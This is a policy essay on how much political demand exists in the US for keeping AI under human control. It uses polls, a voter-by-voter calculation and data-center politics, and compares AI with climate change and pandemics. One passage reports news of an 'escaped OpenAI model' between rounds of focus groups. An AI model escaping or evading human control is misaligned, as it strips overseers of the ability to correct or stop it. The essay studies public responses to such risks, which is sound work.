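AI differs from climate change and pandemics in several ways that could help create political demand. Gallup is the source of this table's poll figures for climate change and pandemics, and of the share of people naming technology.

| | Climate change | Another pandemic | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried or concerned | 66% | 58% | About 60% |
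| Name the subject as the top problem | 1% | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% for all computing and technology |
| Event that could raise its rank | Heat wave, protest or summit | Outbreak at home | Serious incident |
| Whom people can blame | Oil companies, but also drivers | Often nobody | A few well-known companies |
| Chance to act after the harm is obvious | Some damage is permanent, but action still helps | Good, once vaccines exist | Possibly none |

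**Party division** is weaker on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made no difference to the kind of AI rules people preferred, and half of Americans told Pew they agreed with neither party on the subject. This may not last. Democrats and Republicans were once much closer on the causes of global warming, and exit polls in November 2026 already showed a 25-point gap between them on whether they would accept a local data center.

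Agreement between the parties also does little to raise an issue's rank. Even among liberal Democrats, who nearly all accept the danger of climate change, only 3% rank it first. Weak partisan division over AI should help more later, when a bill needs votes from both parties, but it could keep AI out of campaigns. Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties look for issues that divide voters, and so have little reason to build a platform on AI. However, candidates of both parties attacked data centers in the 2026 campaign, which is evidence against this, at least on that issue.

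People can hold specific companies responsible for the risks of AI. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. This fits a wider distrust of elites, since 64% of Americans told Blue Rose Research that the country is rigged for the elite. But climate campaigners have been able to blame oil companies for decades, and that has not been enough to make climate change a higher priority for the public. AI companies also know more about their systems than any legislator does, which gives them an advantage whenever public attention moves elsewhere.

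Visible local effects have clearly produced demand. Keith's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) reports that Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, held a rally in front of a data center site in Saline Township two months after OpenAI and Oracle broke ground there. Pollsters disagree about what bothers people most. Electricity costs were the top reason in Quinnipiac's poll, while the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) concludes that many Americans care more about how a data center might affect life in their community. In both accounts, people are reacting to a physical building, and a gradual loss of control gives them no comparable site to protest.

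Fast change in AI could produce the events that a slow danger lacks. Between the two rounds of focus groups, news broke of the escaped OpenAI model, a real case of what participants had dismissed as conjecture. Most participants in the second round had not heard of the incident until the moderators described it, but many were then horrified. An alarming event may not change people's priorities if it harms few people and competes with other news.

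The pandemic is therefore a better guide than climate change to how a serious AI accident might affect public opinion. The coronavirus rose up Americans' list of problems within weeks of disrupting their lives, and a comparable AI accident could move AI up the list as quickly. Political demand would then come after the harm and probably fade as the harm did. Society can survive that pattern with a disease, despite the damage, but it would be adequate for loss of control only if the first serious accident left people able to prevent the next one.

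### From 100 voters to one

A rough calculation can show where potential political demand is lost. It starts with 100 American voters and estimates how many would base their vote on the danger of losing control of AI.

| Step | Share who continue | Voters left | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are concerned about losing control of AI | 60% | 60 | Measured, in various polls |
| Put AI first among the country's issues | 3.3% | 2 | Puck's poll measured 2% of all likely voters; assumes that all of them are among the 60 |
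| Vote in the midterms | 85% | 1.7 | Measured, as the share who called themselves extremely or very likely to vote |
| Base their vote on AI | 50% | 0.85 | Assumed |

The turnout figure comes from Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) and is probably too high, because people tend to overstate how likely they are to vote. The second step also overestimates, because it counts everyone who puts AI first as motivated by loss of control, when many must be thinking of jobs or data centers. If only a quarter have loss of control in mind, the final figure drops to about 0.2.

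The next table changes one step at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Voters who base their vote on AI |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| All 100 voters become concerned | 1.4 |
| Everyone votes | 1.0 |
| Everyone who puts AI first bases their vote on it | 1.7 |
| One in ten concerned voters puts AI first, up from one in 30 | 2.6 |

The step from concern to priority limits the result most. A campaign that convinced every voter would achieve less than one that got a tenth of the people already concerned to put AI first. That step would still lose the largest share of people unless the true figure for the last step, assumed to be 50%, were below about 3%.

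Realistic persuasion adds very little political demand by itself. Suppose ten of the 100 voters each had an open conversation with a chatbot, and the conversations made about two more of them concerned. At the same rates, that would add three voters in every 10,000.

This assumes that new believers would behave like existing ones. They might do less, as the petition experiments suggest, or a few might change their lives over it. A vivid enough message could also raise the share of believers who put AI first, which none of the experiments measured. People can also create political demand in ways other than voting. Among the country's 174 million registered voters, 0.85% is about 1.5 million people, enough for an effective issue public if many of them also write letters, give money and attend hearings.

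### Would anger about jobs or data centers protect human control?

If belief in the threat adds so little, campaigners might do better to build on worries people already have. Trippenbach and colleagues argue for this. They expect concern about jobs and children to make AI as a whole a higher public priority, and so create demand for broader rules, including some against catastrophic risks.

The focus groups suggest that people may not need to believe AI threatens human control to support policies that reduce that risk. Participants in the first round backed six specific policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The measures Engagious recommends to campaigners include government tests of AI systems, mandatory reports of dangerous incidents and a "kill switch" to turn a system off in a crisis. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific measures like these than "more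 regulation" in general.

But officials choose which demands to satisfy, and so far they have mostly responded to complaints about data centers. Under pressure over these facilities, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas endorsed an "audit" of their development. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania signed an executive order with new rules for authorizing them, as Brookings reports. Neither measure would do much to keep AI systems under human control. By the thermostatic logic, a state that guarantees stable power bills should also expect less public demand for further action.

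Worry about jobs could create demand for several kinds of policy. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the pessimistic statement made people want intervention, but not any particular kind. Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly, and by similar amounts, whichever of the three statements people read. A government could meet the demand for intervention with retraining courses.

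If people lose control gradually, the choice between protecting jobs and providing a universal basic income matters a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep their influence largely because institutions need their work. If so, rules that kept people in important jobs and involved in decisions would protect some human control, even if voters wanted the rules only for the wages. A universal basic income would replace the wages but not the influence. Companies and governments could come to need people less each year, and fewer people might complain because they could live comfortably on the income.

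Preventing a sudden loss of control calls for different measures, such as testing the most powerful systems before release. Anger about data centers could help pass these measures if legislators put them in the same bill as data center rules, for example by making permission to build depend on safety tests. Someone would have to write that bill and defend the testing rules after the dispute over electricity prices was settled, most likely the small minority who already worry about losing control.
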